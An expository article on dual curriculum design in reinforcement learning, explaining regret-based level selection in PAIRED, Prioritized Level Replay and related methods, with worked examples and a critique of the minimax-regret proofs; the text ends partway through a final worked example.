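# Dual curriculum design and the minimax-regret guarantee of robust level replay

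## Levels, regret and worst-case training

Dual curriculum design is a framework in reinforcement learning for deciding which environments an agent trains in. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to increase the total reward. Many training environments come from a program that can produce endless variants. A level is one fully specified variant, such as a single maze layout or race track. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework to give a common account of two earlier methods. PAIRED trains a generator to build levels that are hard for the agent, and Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) sends the agent back to levels it has already met.

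They derived a guarantee from that account about the level on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance. The guarantee holds at an equilibrium of a game between the agent and whatever picks its levels.

### Why someone has to choose the levels

An agent that trains on a few levels can earn a high reward without learning the task. In a single maze, an agent that memorizes a sequence of turns earns as much as one that has learned a general method for finding the goal, and only testing them in a new maze shows the difference. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) reports an extreme case in which each agent trained on one small grid-world level and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. Some of the agents did not generalize at all.

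More levels help, but it takes a surprising number. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents playing CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, overfitted substantially when they had fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeably even with 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the test to a suite of games called Procgen and found that closing the gap between training and test performance could take as many as 10,000 levels. (The usual Procgen test is much stingier. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the standard protocol of 200 training levels per game.)

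Even with an unlimited supply of levels, an agent can overfit to the distribution they come from, as *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) pointed out. Scattering walls at random over a grid almost never produces a labyrinth. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents on random layouts, a practice known as domain randomization, and those agents solved none of their trials in two hand-built test mazes. But Jiang and colleagues noted that this baseline had a budget of 25 walls per maze. With 50 walls, random mazes had enough structure that agents trained on them solved almost all of the test mazes in Jiang and colleagues' study after about 500 million training steps. Domain randomization can therefore train very different agents depending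 on the generator's settings.

### A family of environments as one object

From here on the agent is the student, and any process that picks its next level is a teacher. To describe the whole family of levels at once, Dennis and colleagues defined the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. The ordinary, fully specified version has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O, a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state, an observation function I that gives what the student sees in each state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The underspecified version adds a set Θ of free parameters:

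M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩, with T : S × A × Θ → Δ(S),

where Δ(S) stands for the probability distributions over states. Choosing one θ from Θ fixes everything that was left open, and the result is a level. The original definition also lets θ change from one time step to the next, which suits a robot that suffers varying pushes. For mazes it is enough to hold θ fixed for an episode.

In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, θ specifies the student's starting tile, the goal and up to 50 walls on a 13-by-13 grid. Fifty walls can be arranged in more than 10⁴⁰ ways, so nobody can train on every level. The student sees a 5-by-5 window and the direction it faces, but never θ. It therefore has to use one policy for every level, and that policy cannot behave differently on two levels until the student has observed a difference between them.

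Write π for a policy. Its value on a level is the discounted reward it collects there on average:

V^θ(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T].

Regret compares that value with the best that any policy could have achieved on the same level:

Regret^θ(π) = max over π′ of V^θ(π′) − V^θ(π).

In the maze task, a student that reaches the goal after M of T allowed steps earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that never reaches it earns 0. Suppose the limit is 250 steps, the shortest route takes 50, and the student takes 100. Ignoring discounting, the student earns 0.64 where 0.82 was possible, so its regret is 0.18. If it had never reached the goal, its regret would have been 0.82. Regret is a demanding standard because the comparison policy π′ may work in this maze and fail in all others.

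A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret over all levels in Θ. The lowest worst-case regret that any policy can reach is

R* = min over π of max over θ of Regret^θ(π),

and a policy that reaches it is a minimax-regret policy. The formulation has lasted: *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the problem in the same form. Readers who know the theory of reinforcement learning should keep it apart from another use of the word. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, that literature mostly studies how fast a learner's accumulated regret grows over time, whereas here regret belongs to one policy on one level.

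### Three aims on one table

Suppose a generator produces 70% open rooms, 10% winding mazes and 20% sealed mazes, where walls block off the goal. The student can dash straight ahead, search methodically or stand still. Moving about in a sealed maze gives a return of −1, and missing the goal on either of the other levels gives 0. The numbers are invented, and the first three columns of figures give each policy's return on each level.

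| Policy | Open room | Winding maze | Sealed maze | Average return | Worst return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 100 | 0 | −1 | 69.8 | −1 | 60 |
| Search | 60 | 60 | −1 | 47.8 | −1 | 40 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A different row is best for each aim. Dashing has the highest average return because the winding mazes where it fails are rare. Standing still has the highest worst-case return because it alone avoids the loss of 1 in the sealed maze. Searching has the lowest worst-case regret, at 40 in the open room, compared with 60 for dashing in the winding maze and 100 for standing still in the open room.

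A teacher that minimizes the student's return picks the sealed maze against both dashing and searching, because −1 is the lowest return in both rows, and the student's best response is to stop moving. If moving carried no penalty, every policy would earn 0 there and the student would have nothing to learn. Regret in the sealed maze is at most 1, because no policy can earn more than 0 there. A teacher that maximizes regret therefore picks the winding maze against a student that dashes and the open room against one that searches, and the student could improve on both levels.

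In practice, return-minimizing adversaries do tend towards impossible levels. Dennis and colleagues let such an adversary apply forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Once they lifted the limits on its strength, the adversary could make the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. In the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues, students of a return-minimizing teacher averaged a return of 0.0 across eight unfamiliar test mazes, compared with 0.4 for students trained on random levels. On this evidence, training for worst-case return is worse than training on random levels, at least where some levels are impossible.

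All three aims are older than reinforcement learning. Decision theorists know them as Laplace's principle of insufficient reason (treat all cases as equally likely and maximize the average), Wald's maximin rule and Savage's minimax-regret rule. Minimax regret limits missed opportunity, so it can accept a poor result where no choice could have done much better. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the example of an ice-cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. A medium order has the best expected profit and the best worst-case profit (200 dollars). Minimax regret instead selects the large order, which earns only 100 dollars in cold weather, because a vendor with a medium order would miss out on 250 dollars in hot weather.

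Dennis and colleagues argue against maximizing average return with an example that works only if the student cannot randomize among policies. In their table, one policy earns 75 on each of five levels, while each of five others earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. Average return favours these specialists, 80 to 75, although each fails completely on a different level. But a student that picks one of the five specialists at random before each episode has an expected return of 80 on every level, and its worst-case regret is 20, against 25 for the steady policy. Average return and worst-case regret therefore both favour the random mix over the steady policy.

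Randomizing also lowers the worst-case regret in the invented table above. A student that dashes with probability 0.4 and searches otherwise has an expected regret of 0.6 × 40 = 24 in the open room and 0.4 × 60 = 24 in the winding maze. Its worst-case regret is therefore 24, compared with 40 for a student that always searches, so R* has to be calculated with random choices included.

### Best responses and equilibrium

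Two levels are enough to show why randomness is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student, with the goal at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other. Suppose the student earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for missing it, so the best possible return is 1 in both mazes. Each cell gives the student's return followed by its regret.

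| | Goal on the left | Goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Student goes left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Student goes right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's payoff when the other player's strategy is fixed. If the student always goes left, the best response of a regret-maximizing teacher is the maze with the goal on the right. The student's best response is then to go right, so the teacher switches mazes. This cycle continues unless both players use mixed strategies, meaning they choose among their options with fixed probabilities. For a teacher, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over levels.

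When both players choose between their two options with equal probability, the student expects a return of 0.5 whichever way it turns, and the teacher expects a regret of 0.5 whichever maze it picks. Neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The student's worst-case regret is then 0.5. No policy can lower it, because a student that goes left with probability q has regret 1 − q in one maze and q in the other, and the larger of the two is at least 0.5. More training will not remove this regret, because the student cannot tell the mazes apart.

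Training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, so the theory also needs a definition of an approximate one. Suppose the student goes left 60% of the time and the teacher puts the goal on the right 60% of the time. The student's expected return is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. It could get 0.60 by always going right, which is 0.12 more. The teacher's expected regret is 0.52, and it could get 0.60 by always putting the goal on the right, which is 0.08 more. Since neither player can gain more than 0.12 by changing strategy, the pair is a 0.12-approximate equilibrium. The student's worst-case regret is 0.60, which is 0.10 above R*.

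### Why the student can simply maximize return

In the game that Jiang and colleagues start from, the student's payoff is its return and the teacher's payoff is the student's regret. This game is not zero-sum, because one player's gain is not always matched by the other's loss. In the three-policy table, the two payoffs add up to 100 in the open room, 60 in the winding maze and 0 in the sealed one, so the total depends on the level. The proof in their appendix still uses the minimax theorem, a result about zero-sum games, and omits the short step needed to justify this.

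Write m(θ) for the best return that any policy can get on level θ, and let the teacher draw levels from some fixed distribution μ. Taking averages over μ in the definition of regret gives

E[Regret^θ(π)] = E[m(θ)] − E[V^θ(π)].

The policy π does not appear in the first term on the right, so for a fixed distribution of levels, the policy with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected regret. In the three-policy table, suppose the teacher splits its levels evenly between open rooms and winding mazes. Dashing then has an expected return of 50 and an expected regret of 30, searching has 60 and 20, and standing still has 0 and 80. Return and regret add up to 80 for each policy, and searching ranks first on both measures.

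Switching from one policy to another raises the student's expected return by exactly as much as it lowers its expected regret. Replacing the student's payoff with minus its regret therefore changes neither its best responses nor how far a policy falls short of them. The new game is zero-sum and has the same exact and approximate equilibria as the old one. This equivalence requires a teacher that maximizes regret, because a teacher that minimizes return plays a different game, in which it chooses the sealed maze.

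Another, practical benefit is that the student can run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on ordinary rewards, and only the teacher has to use regret. Dennis and colleagues trained some students on reward and others on regret, which they estimated by comparison with a second learning agent. Students trained on reward learned more complex behaviour, probably because the second agent's fluctuating performance made the regret signal noisy. However, the students in their transfer tests had trained on regret.

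Because the equivalent game is zero-sum, the minimax theorem applies, and in any equilibrium the student's worst-case regret equals R*. An equilibrium always exists when the game is finite, as Beukman and colleagues note, but training may not find it. The theorem also gives a way to check a proposed solution, which statisticians use too. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) proves that a rule for choosing between treatments is minimax-regret by giving a strategy for nature such that the rule and the strategy are best responses to each other.

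The same check works on the three-policy table. Suppose the student dashes 40% of the time and searches 60%, while the teacher chooses the open room 60% of the time and the winding maze 40%. Dashing and searching then both return 60 on average, and standing still returns 0, so the student can't gain by changing its mix. The teacher gets a regret of 24 from either level it uses and would get only 1 from the unsolvable sealed maze, so it never trains the student there. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, and R* is 24.

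## One student with two teachers

In the three-policy table, a few lines of arithmetic give the levels that a regret-maximizing teacher should use. In practice, there are far too many levels to check, the best possible return on a level is seldom known, and the student changes after every update. PAIRED and PLR handle these problems differently. Jiang and colleagues saw that each method is strong where the other is weak, and their framework puts both kinds of teacher into one game.

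### Training a generator to find hard levels

Dennis and colleagues describe a teacher as a rule that takes the student's current policy and returns a distribution over levels. In domain randomization, that distribution is the same whatever the policy. For the maze task, the teacher draws the positions of the student, the goal and every wall uniformly at random. The student then plays the maze, and the learning algorithm updates the policy. A student that has already learned to cross open rooms keeps getting them at the same rate until training ends.

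PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, uses the results of each round to change the levels in the next. It needs two students. The protagonist is the one that the designer wants to keep, and the antagonist is a second learner whose returns stand in for the best possible ones. A round has four steps:

1. The generator builds a level. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, it places the student's starting tile, then the goal, then one wall at a time, and before each placement it observes the whole unfinished maze.
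2. Both students play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Learning updates push the generator and the antagonist towards a larger gap, and the protagonist towards a smaller one.

Jiang and colleagues describe a version in which each student maximizes its own return. This change does not affect the best responses when the distribution of levels is fixed, by the argument given earlier for return and regret.

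The generator gets no reward for a sealed maze, because both students fail and the gap between their returns is zero. If the protagonist fails in two mazes that the antagonist can solve, the generator gets more reward for the easier one. Suppose the antagonist solves one maze in 25 steps and the other in 100, with a limit of 250. Its returns are 0.91 and 0.64, so the gap is larger in the shorter maze. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the gap there closes and the generator has to move on to harder ones. Dennis and colleagues expect this process to produce a curriculum without anyone having to rank the mazes by difficulty.

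However, the antagonist is only a substitute for the best policy, and it may fail on the same levels as the protagonist. Suppose there are two levels, A and B, and solving either is worth 1. Both students can solve A, neither can solve B, and the generator always offers A. The generator gains nothing by switching to B, because both students fail there. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve B, because B never comes up. The protagonist already gets the full return on A. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist's regret on B is 1.

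Dennis and colleagues exclude such cases with an extra condition. They prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium if the generator and the antagonist are also playing a joint best response, meaning that the two cannot gain even by changing strategy together. In the example, they could gain 1 by moving to B together. Without the condition, Dennis and colleagues show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This guarantee is weak, since in the example it holds on B even though both of them get 0 there.

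Training the generator is also hard in practice. Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, call it the Achilles' heel of methods like PAIRED. The generator may place dozens of walls before it receives any reward, and the learning algorithm has to work out which placements mattered. Both students also keep changing, so a maze that earned a high reward earlier may earn nothing now.

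### Going back to levels that score well

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) requires much less of the generator, which can be any program that always produces the same level from the same number. PLR leaves that program unchanged and adjusts only how often the student returns to levels the program has already produced.

Before each episode, PLR randomly selects either a new level or one to replay. The student plays the level, and the learning algorithm updates the policy from that episode whether the level is new or replayed. PLR then scores the level and records when the student played it. Later replays favour levels with high scores and levels with out-of-date scores. When the supply of levels is unlimited, PLR keeps only a limited buffer of high-scoring levels.

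The original score is the average size of the student's errors in predicting its own future reward. For tasks where rewards are rare, Jiang justifies this choice with what he calls the Value Correction Hypothesis. On a level far beyond its ability, the student always fails and soon predicts failure accurately, so the score is low. On a level that it can solve some of the time, its returns keep changing and its predictions are often wrong. Replaying levels with large errors should therefore keep the student near the edge of its ability. This argument concerns which levels are worth practising and implies nothing about the student's worst case. The score also does not estimate regret, and Jiang and colleagues had to replace it before they could prove anything.

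PLR is still in use. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes it as widely adopted and extended, and uses its rule for sampling from the buffer.

PAIRED's teacher is a generator that can in principle create an endless sequence of new structures, including ones that random sampling would almost never produce. But it adapts only through many small updates to its policy. PLR's teacher is a curator, which can react after a single episode because a level's new score affects the next draw from the buffer. However, it cannot add a wall to a maze or create a track that has not already been sampled.

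Jiang and colleagues argue that choosing among random levels is still a way of designing them. Suppose one random maze in 200 has a long, winding route. After 20,000 fresh mazes, the generator will have produced about 100 of them, and a curator that keeps them can train the student mostly on winding mazes, even though the generator rarely produces them. The drawback is that the other 19,900 mazes must be tried out too. The same reasoning supports adding a curator to a trained generator, so that the generator supplies unusual levels and the curator switches quickly among them.

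### The dual curriculum game

Jiang and colleagues first define a base game between the student and one teacher. The student's strategy set is Π, the set of all policies, and the teacher's is Θ. As before, either player may randomize. The student's payoff is its return,

U_s(π, θ) = V^θ(π),

and the teacher's payoff depends on its type. A teacher with the regret objective receives

U^R(π, θ) = Regret^θ(π),

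the student's regret on the level. (The paper writes this out with "argmax" where it needs "max", since a payoff has to be a number.) A teacher with the constant objective receives

U^U(π, θ) = C

whatever happens. The constant objective is how the theory represents random sampling. Strictly speaking, it does not make a teacher random, because a player whose payoff never changes has every strategy as a best response. The theory has to add that this teacher draws from a fixed random distribution.

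The dual curriculum game has a student and two teachers, with strategy sets Π, Θ and Θ. Teacher 1 supplies the level with probability p and teacher 2 with probability 1 − p. If U₁ and U₂ are the objectives that the teachers would have in the base game, the three payoffs are:

- for teacher 1, p · U₁(π, θ₁);
- for teacher 2, (1 − p) · U₂(π, θ₂);
- for the student, p · V^θ₁(π) + (1 − p) · V^θ₂(π).

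Neither teacher's payoff depends on the other's level, so each teacher's best response depends only on the student's policy. Multiplying a teacher's objective by a positive constant doesn't change that best response. The student's levels come from a single distribution that mixes the two teachers' choices in the proportions p and 1 − p, so the student doesn't need information about which teacher chose each level.

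The three-policy table shows how much depends on p. Suppose teacher 1 maximizes regret and teacher 2 draws levels at the generator's original rates. On teacher 2's levels alone, dashing returns 69.8 on average and searching returns 47.8. If the student dashes, teacher 1 always chooses the winding maze, where dashing returns 0 and searching returns 60.

If p is 0.5, dashing is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 69.8 = 34.9 to the student, and searching is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 47.8 = 53.9, so the student does better by switching to searching. If p is 0.2, dashing is worth 55.8 and searching only 50.2, so the student keeps dashing and teacher 1 keeps choosing the winding maze. The student and both teachers are then in equilibrium, with the student's worst-case regret at 60, although R* is 24. Teacher 1 is choosing correctly, but its share of the training is too small to outweigh the random levels.

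For this reason, p has to mean the training share, the fraction of the student's training levels that come from the regret-maximizing teacher. The replay rate, the probability that an episode uses a buffered level, can differ from this share. Jiang and colleagues use p for the training share in the game, the replay rate in their account of PLR, and the chance of a fresh level in their account of REPAIRED.

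### Where each method fits

Domain randomization is the case with a random generator and no curator, so p is 0. PAIRED has a regret-maximizing generator and no curator, so p is 1. PLR pairs a random generator with a curator. If its replay rate is 0.5 and episodes are of similar length, half of the training comes from the curator and p is 0.5. (This treats the curator as a regret maximizer, which requires a better score than the original one.)

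Robust PLR, the variant that Jiang and colleagues derived from the game, generates and replays levels in the same way but learns only from the replays. The student plays each fresh level with its policy frozen, and the episode is used only to score the level. At a replay rate of 0.5, the student still spends half of its episodes on fresh levels, but p is 1 because it doesn't learn from them.

REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED) combines a trained generator with a curator. As in PAIRED, there is a generator and two students, a protagonist and an antagonist. Each student has its own level buffer. At the start of each episode, the algorithm randomly chooses between a new level and a replayed one.

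- **Fresh level.** The generator builds one level and both students play it, but neither of them learns from it. The gap between their returns is the generator's reward, and the learning algorithm updates the generator.
- **Replay.** The protagonist gets a level from its buffer and the antagonist gets one from its own. Each student learns from the rewards on its own level. The generator's policy stays as it was.

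After either kind of episode, the algorithm scores the levels for each student separately and updates the two buffers. Since the students usually replay different levels, only fresh levels allow the direct comparison that the generator learns from. Jiang and colleagues hoped that training only on the highest-regret levels would make up for the inefficiency of the PAIRED generator. But a higher replay rate also means fewer updates for a generator that is already slow to adapt. The researchers suggest that this is why, late in training, the mazes grew in complexity more slowly under REPAIRED than under PAIRED.

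ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), the method of Parker-Holder and colleagues, makes new levels by altering old ones. It follows robust PLR until the student has trained on a replayed level, then makes a handful of random changes to that level, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal. The student tries the edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. In the maze experiments, the process began with empty rooms.

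Editing makes sense only if small changes to a level usually cause small changes in regret, which Parker-Holder and colleagues name as their key assumption. The required behaviour can still change a lot while regret stays high. For example, they show three edits of one maze that give the student similar first observations. In one, the student can reach the goal by going up or left, in another the goal is on the left, and in the last a wall blocks the left-hand path. A student that has memorized a single route will fail in at least one of these mazes.

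The table sets the six methods side by side. "Regret" stands for the intended objective, which every algorithm has to estimate.

| Method | Generator | Generator's objective | Curator | Curator's objective | Levels that give gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Random sampling | Constant | None | – | All (every level is fresh) |
| PAIRED | Trained policy | Regret, from the gap between two students | None | – | All (every level is fresh) |
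| PLR | Random sampling | Constant | One buffer | Size of prediction errors in the original version | Fresh and replayed |
| Robust PLR | Random sampling | Constant | One buffer | Regret | Replayed only |
| REPAIRED | Trained policy | Regret, from the gap between two students | One buffer per student | Regret | Replayed only |
| ACCEL | Random sampling, then random edits of replayed levels | Constant | One buffer | Regret | Replayed only |

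The entry for PAIRED is simplified. In the dual curriculum game, the regret objective already includes the maximum over all policies, so no antagonist has to learn. The earlier example with levels A and B can arise in the PAIRED algorithm and with the generator in REPAIRED, but not in the game, because a teacher that knew the true regret would choose B at once.

The scheme also extends to games with an opponent, where the same level can be easy or hard depending on the opponent. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) trains one student for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The method uses frozen copies of the student from earlier in training as opponents and gives each its own level buffer. It favours the opponent whose buffer holds the highest-regret level, though every opponent keeps some chance of selection. As in robust PLR, the student learns only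 from replayed levels. A small table of invented regrets for three opponents and four levels illustrates why the level and opponent should be chosen together. Pairing the level and the opponent with the highest average regrets gives a regret of 0.4, but another pair has a regret of 0.6. The averages miss that pair because its level is easy against the other two opponents. The paper's theorem describes an equilibrium in which the levels follow a regret-maximizing distribution and the student plays as well as it can against opponents that know the level when the student does not.

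### What the game leaves out

Jiang and colleagues explain their main theorem by observing that the two teachers do not affect each other's behaviour. This is correct for the game, where both teachers may choose any level in Θ and neither payoff depends on the other teacher's level. During training, however, the curator can choose only from its buffer, and every level in the buffer came from the generator. In ACCEL, the curator also influences the generator, because the levels it replays become the parents of new ones.

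The omission matters most at p = 1, the value that describes robust PLR. There the random teacher's objective is multiplied by zero and its levels disappear from the student's payoff, so the game is the same as one with no random teacher. In the algorithm, however, that teacher supplies every level on which the student trains. Similarly, the fresh levels from REPAIRED's generator have no weight in the student's training, but the generator supplies every level that enters either buffer.

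Suppose the generator never produces a winding maze. In the three-policy table, a student that always dashes has a regret of 0 in every open room and 1 in every sealed maze, so even a curator with perfect scores can't find a level in the buffer with a regret above 1. But the student's regret in a winding maze is 60, so if winding mazes belong to Θ, its worst-case regret is also 60.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that replay methods depend completely on the quality of the levels the generator proposes. A result for a curator that can choose any level in Θ applies to a real buffer only if the buffer contains levels where the student's regret is close to its maximum.

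## What an equilibrium between the teachers and the student guarantees

Suppose both teachers can choose any level in Θ, as in the dual curriculum game, and the three players have reached an equilibrium. How close is the student's worst-case regret to R*?

With one regret-maximizing teacher, the minimax theorem implies that the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium equals R*. Dennis and colleagues used the same theorem for PAIRED by treating the generator and the antagonist as one player, which leaves a two-player zero-sum game against the protagonist. This approach fails when a second teacher has a different objective, because no single opponent can then have both teachers' objectives. Jiang and colleagues instead merge the two teachers' levels into one distribution and calculate how far the result is from an equilibrium of the base game, which has only one teacher.

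### Merging the two teachers

Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the distributions from which the two teachers draw levels at equilibrium. The merged distribution is

μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₂,

which means drawing from μ₁ with probability p and from μ₂ otherwise. Write V(π, μ) for the student's average return on levels from μ, and U₁(π, μ) and U₂(π, μ) for the average values of the two teachers' objectives there. Jiang and colleagues define B as the maximum difference between U₁ and U₂, comparing the two objectives for the same policy on the same level.

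Their Theorem 1 shows that if (π, μ₁, μ₂) is a Nash equilibrium of the dual curriculum game, then π and μ form an approximate equilibrium of the base game. The quality of the approximation depends on the single teacher's objective in that game. The last three columns give the bounds for B = 1.

| Single teacher's objective | Most that any player can gain | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
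| Joint, pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂ | 2Bp(1 − p) | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Teacher 1's, U₁ | 2B(1 − p) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Teacher 2's, U₂ | 2Bp | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |

If p is close to 1, nearly all the levels come from teacher 1, so the merged distribution is close to what a teacher with objective U₁ would choose. The same holds for teacher 2 when p is close to 0. The joint bound is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 0.5. If the teachers have the same objective, B is zero, so all three bounds are zero.

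### The teachers' half of the proof

The proof begins with the joint objective of the dual curriculum game, where the student's payoff is pV(π, μ₁) + (1 − p)V(π, μ₂). This equals V(π, μ), where μ is the merged distribution. The equilibrium policy π is therefore a best response to μ, and only the merged teacher might gain by changing its strategy.

That teacher draws from μ₁ with probability p, and its objective gives U₁ a weight of p. Its payoff therefore has four parts:

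p²U₁(π, μ₁) + p(1 − p)U₂(π, μ₁) + p(1 − p)U₁(π, μ₂) + (1 − p)²U₂(π, μ₂).

In the two outer terms, each teacher's levels count towards that teacher's own objective. The two middle terms apply one teacher's objective to the other's levels. Since the objectives never differ by more than B,

U₂(π, μ₁) ≥ U₁(π, μ₁) − B and U₁(π, μ₂) ≥ U₂(π, μ₂) − B.

Putting these into the middle terms shows that the merged teacher's payoff is at least

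pU₁(π, μ₁) + (1 − p)U₂(π, μ₂) − 2Bp(1 − p).

Without the subtraction at the end, this is the most that any distribution could achieve, because at equilibrium μ₁ already gives the highest possible U₁ against π and μ₂ the highest possible U₂. A single teacher has to use the same levels for both objectives. So the merged teacher can gain at most 2Bp(1 − p) by switching to another distribution, which is the first bound in the table.

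### The student's half

For the other two bounds, Jiang and colleagues note that teacher 1 is already playing a best response to the student, and they try to show that the student is playing an approximate best response to teacher 1. This now pairs π with μ₁, although the theorem pairs it with μ.

Let ρ be a best response to μ₁ alone. Because π is a best response to the merged distribution, V(ρ, μ) ≤ V(π, μ). The proof bounds the left side from below,

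V(ρ, μ) = pV(ρ, μ₁) + (1 − p)V(ρ, μ₂) ≥ V(ρ, μ₁) − (1 − p)B,

and the right side from above,

V(π, μ) = pV(π, μ₁) + (1 − p)V(π, μ₂) ≤ V(π, μ₁) + (1 − p)B.

Together these give V(π, μ₁) ≥ V(ρ, μ₁) − 2B(1 − p), so if the student faced only teacher 1, it could gain at most 2B(1 − p) by changing its policy. The same argument with the teachers swapped gives a bound of 2Bp for teacher 2.

Both inequalities assume that one policy's returns on the two teachers' levels differ by at most B. But B measures the difference between the teachers' objectives, and the student's return can vary widely between levels even if those objectives are identical.

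The two T-shaped mazes give a counterexample to the argument. Let both teachers maximize regret, with p = 0.5. Teacher 1 always puts the goal on the left, teacher 2 always puts it on the right, and the student turns left half the time. Together, the teachers' levels form the same even mix as in the earlier equilibrium, so this is an equilibrium of the dual curriculum game. The teachers have the same objective, so B = 0. But against teacher 1 alone, the student earns 0.5 and could earn 1 by always turning left, so the last step of the proof fails because it would require 0.5 ≥ 1.

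The student's half becomes correct if B is defined as the range of the student's returns. In the T-shaped mazes that range is 1, and the inequality becomes 0.5 ≥ 1 − 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0, which is true but uninformative. Jiang repeats the theorem, the definition of B and the proof in his 2023 thesis without this change.

The theorem itself survives with B as printed. A short argument that is not in the paper proves the second bound for the pair that the theorem names, π and μ. The student has nothing to gain, as before, so it remains to check a single teacher with objective U₁. On teacher 2's levels,

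U₁(π, μ₂) ≥ U₂(π, μ₂) − B ≥ U₂(π, μ₁) − B ≥ U₁(π, μ₁) − 2B.

The middle step holds because μ₂ is teacher 2's best response, and the outer steps use the definition of B. Only a share 1 − p of the merged levels comes from μ₂, so the teacher can gain at most 2B(1 − p). The third bound follows similarly.

The merged distribution is nearly a best response to the student if the teachers' objectives are similar. Separately, the student is nearly a best response to teacher 1 alone if teacher 1 supplies most of the levels, though how close it comes depends on the range of returns.

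### A regret teacher and a random one

PLR needs the result about the student and teacher 1. In Corollary 1, teacher 1 maximizes regret and teacher 2 draws levels at random. Jiang and colleagues assume that every return lies between B⁻ and B⁺, so any two returns differ by at most B⁺ − B⁻. That bound can replace B in the student's half, so the confusion over B does not affect this corollary.

(The interval also bounds the difference between the teachers' objectives, as long as the random teacher's constant payoff C is a sensible number. Regret lies between 0 and B⁺ − B⁻, so C should too. With C set to a million, B would be enormous although nobody's behaviour had changed.)

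The bound on worst-case regret then takes three steps.

1. At equilibrium, teacher 1 uses only levels where the student's regret is as large as possible. The student's average regret on μ₁ is therefore its worst-case regret.
2. By the student's half, the student's return on μ₁ is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best possible. For a fixed distribution of levels, a shortfall in return is an equal excess in regret, so the student's average regret on μ₁ exceeds the lowest possible average by no more than that amount.
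3. The lowest possible average on μ₁ is at most R*. A minimax-regret policy has a regret of at most R* on every level, so its average cannot be higher on any distribution.

Hence

worst-case regret of π ≤ R* + 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p).

At p = 1 the last term disappears, and the student's worst-case regret is exactly R*. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the student should not learn from random levels, which is the idea behind robust PLR.

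The inequality in the corollary's formula is reversed. As printed, it makes worst-case regret at least R* minus 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), which is trivially true because no policy's worst-case regret is below R*. The formula also has π in the antagonist's place. The sentence before the formula and the proof both give the intended result, that π's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the optimum.

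The discussion after the corollary uses p for the other teacher's share of the levels. Jiang and colleagues write that the student reaches a minimax-regret policy if p, the probability of using a newly generated level directly, is set to 0. In the corollary, p is the regret-maximizing teacher's share and has to be 1. Setting that p to 0 would remove the regret-maximizing teacher and leave only domain randomization. Jiang's thesis repeats both the reversed inequality and the change in what p means.

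### How much the bound is worth

A policy's regret can never exceed B⁺ − B⁻, the gap between the best and worst possible returns. At p = 0.5, Corollary 1 bounds worst-case regret by R* + (B⁺ − B⁻), so it rules nothing out. The bound starts to be informative only when

p > 1/2 + R* / (2(B⁺ − B⁻)).

If returns run from 0 to 1 and R* is 0.2, for example, p has to exceed 0.6. Jiang and colleagues see the corollary as some justification for the robustness of ordinary PLR. The inequality offers no such justification for a version that takes half its training from replays, but it shows that the guarantee improves as the share of replayed levels rises.

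The bound may also be far too pessimistic. In the earlier three-policy table, returns run from −1 to 100 and R* is 24. At p = 0.5 the corollary bounds worst-case regret at 24 + 101 = 125, more than any policy in the table can incur. The equilibrium can be worked out exactly. The random teacher draws 70% open rooms, 10% winding mazes and 20% sealed mazes. Suppose the regret-maximizing teacher draws 38% open rooms and 62% winding mazes, and the student dashes 40% of the time and searches otherwise.

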